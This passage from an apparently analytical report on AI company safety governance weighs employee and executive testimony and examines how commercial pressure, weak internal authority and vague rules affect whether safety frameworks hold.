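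The cost of speaking out can also be a reason to believe former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up shares in the company so that he could criticise it. This shows that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Current employees, by contrast, have pay, friendships and a belief in the company's mission that all encourage them to see its decisions as reasonable. Executives' statements are most credible when they accompany a costly action. In August, for example, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outran its safety work, and the company decided to slow the release of Astra (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

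### Agreement with the predicted conditions

Staff describe pressure to save time or money more consistently than any other condition. Ethics staff described this pressure in 2022 in ordinary product launches, Leike in 2024 in relation to computing power, and Karnofsky in 2026 in relation to capability thresholds. A researcher named Marks told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told TIME, in a remark Gallagher quotes, that the company couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". People with such different interests are unlikely to have invented the same pressure, though they disagree about whether it excuses the companies.

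There is less support for the prediction that a measure fails when few people inside the company believe in it. Most of the ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues had sympathetic coworkers but lacked the authority to delay a launch. An AI company could likewise employ hundreds of people who care about safety and still have a framework that none of them can enforce.

Staff accounts differ on whether vague rules are a problem. Engineers who asked for a fairness threshold wanted more precision, and Anthropic's staff in effect wanted the same when they disagreed about the security standard. But Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy that found ambiguous requirements gave privacy professionals more power, because their companies had to rely on their judgement. Vague rules may therefore help when a company trusts its experts, but do harm when the person interpreting them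 also has a product to launch.
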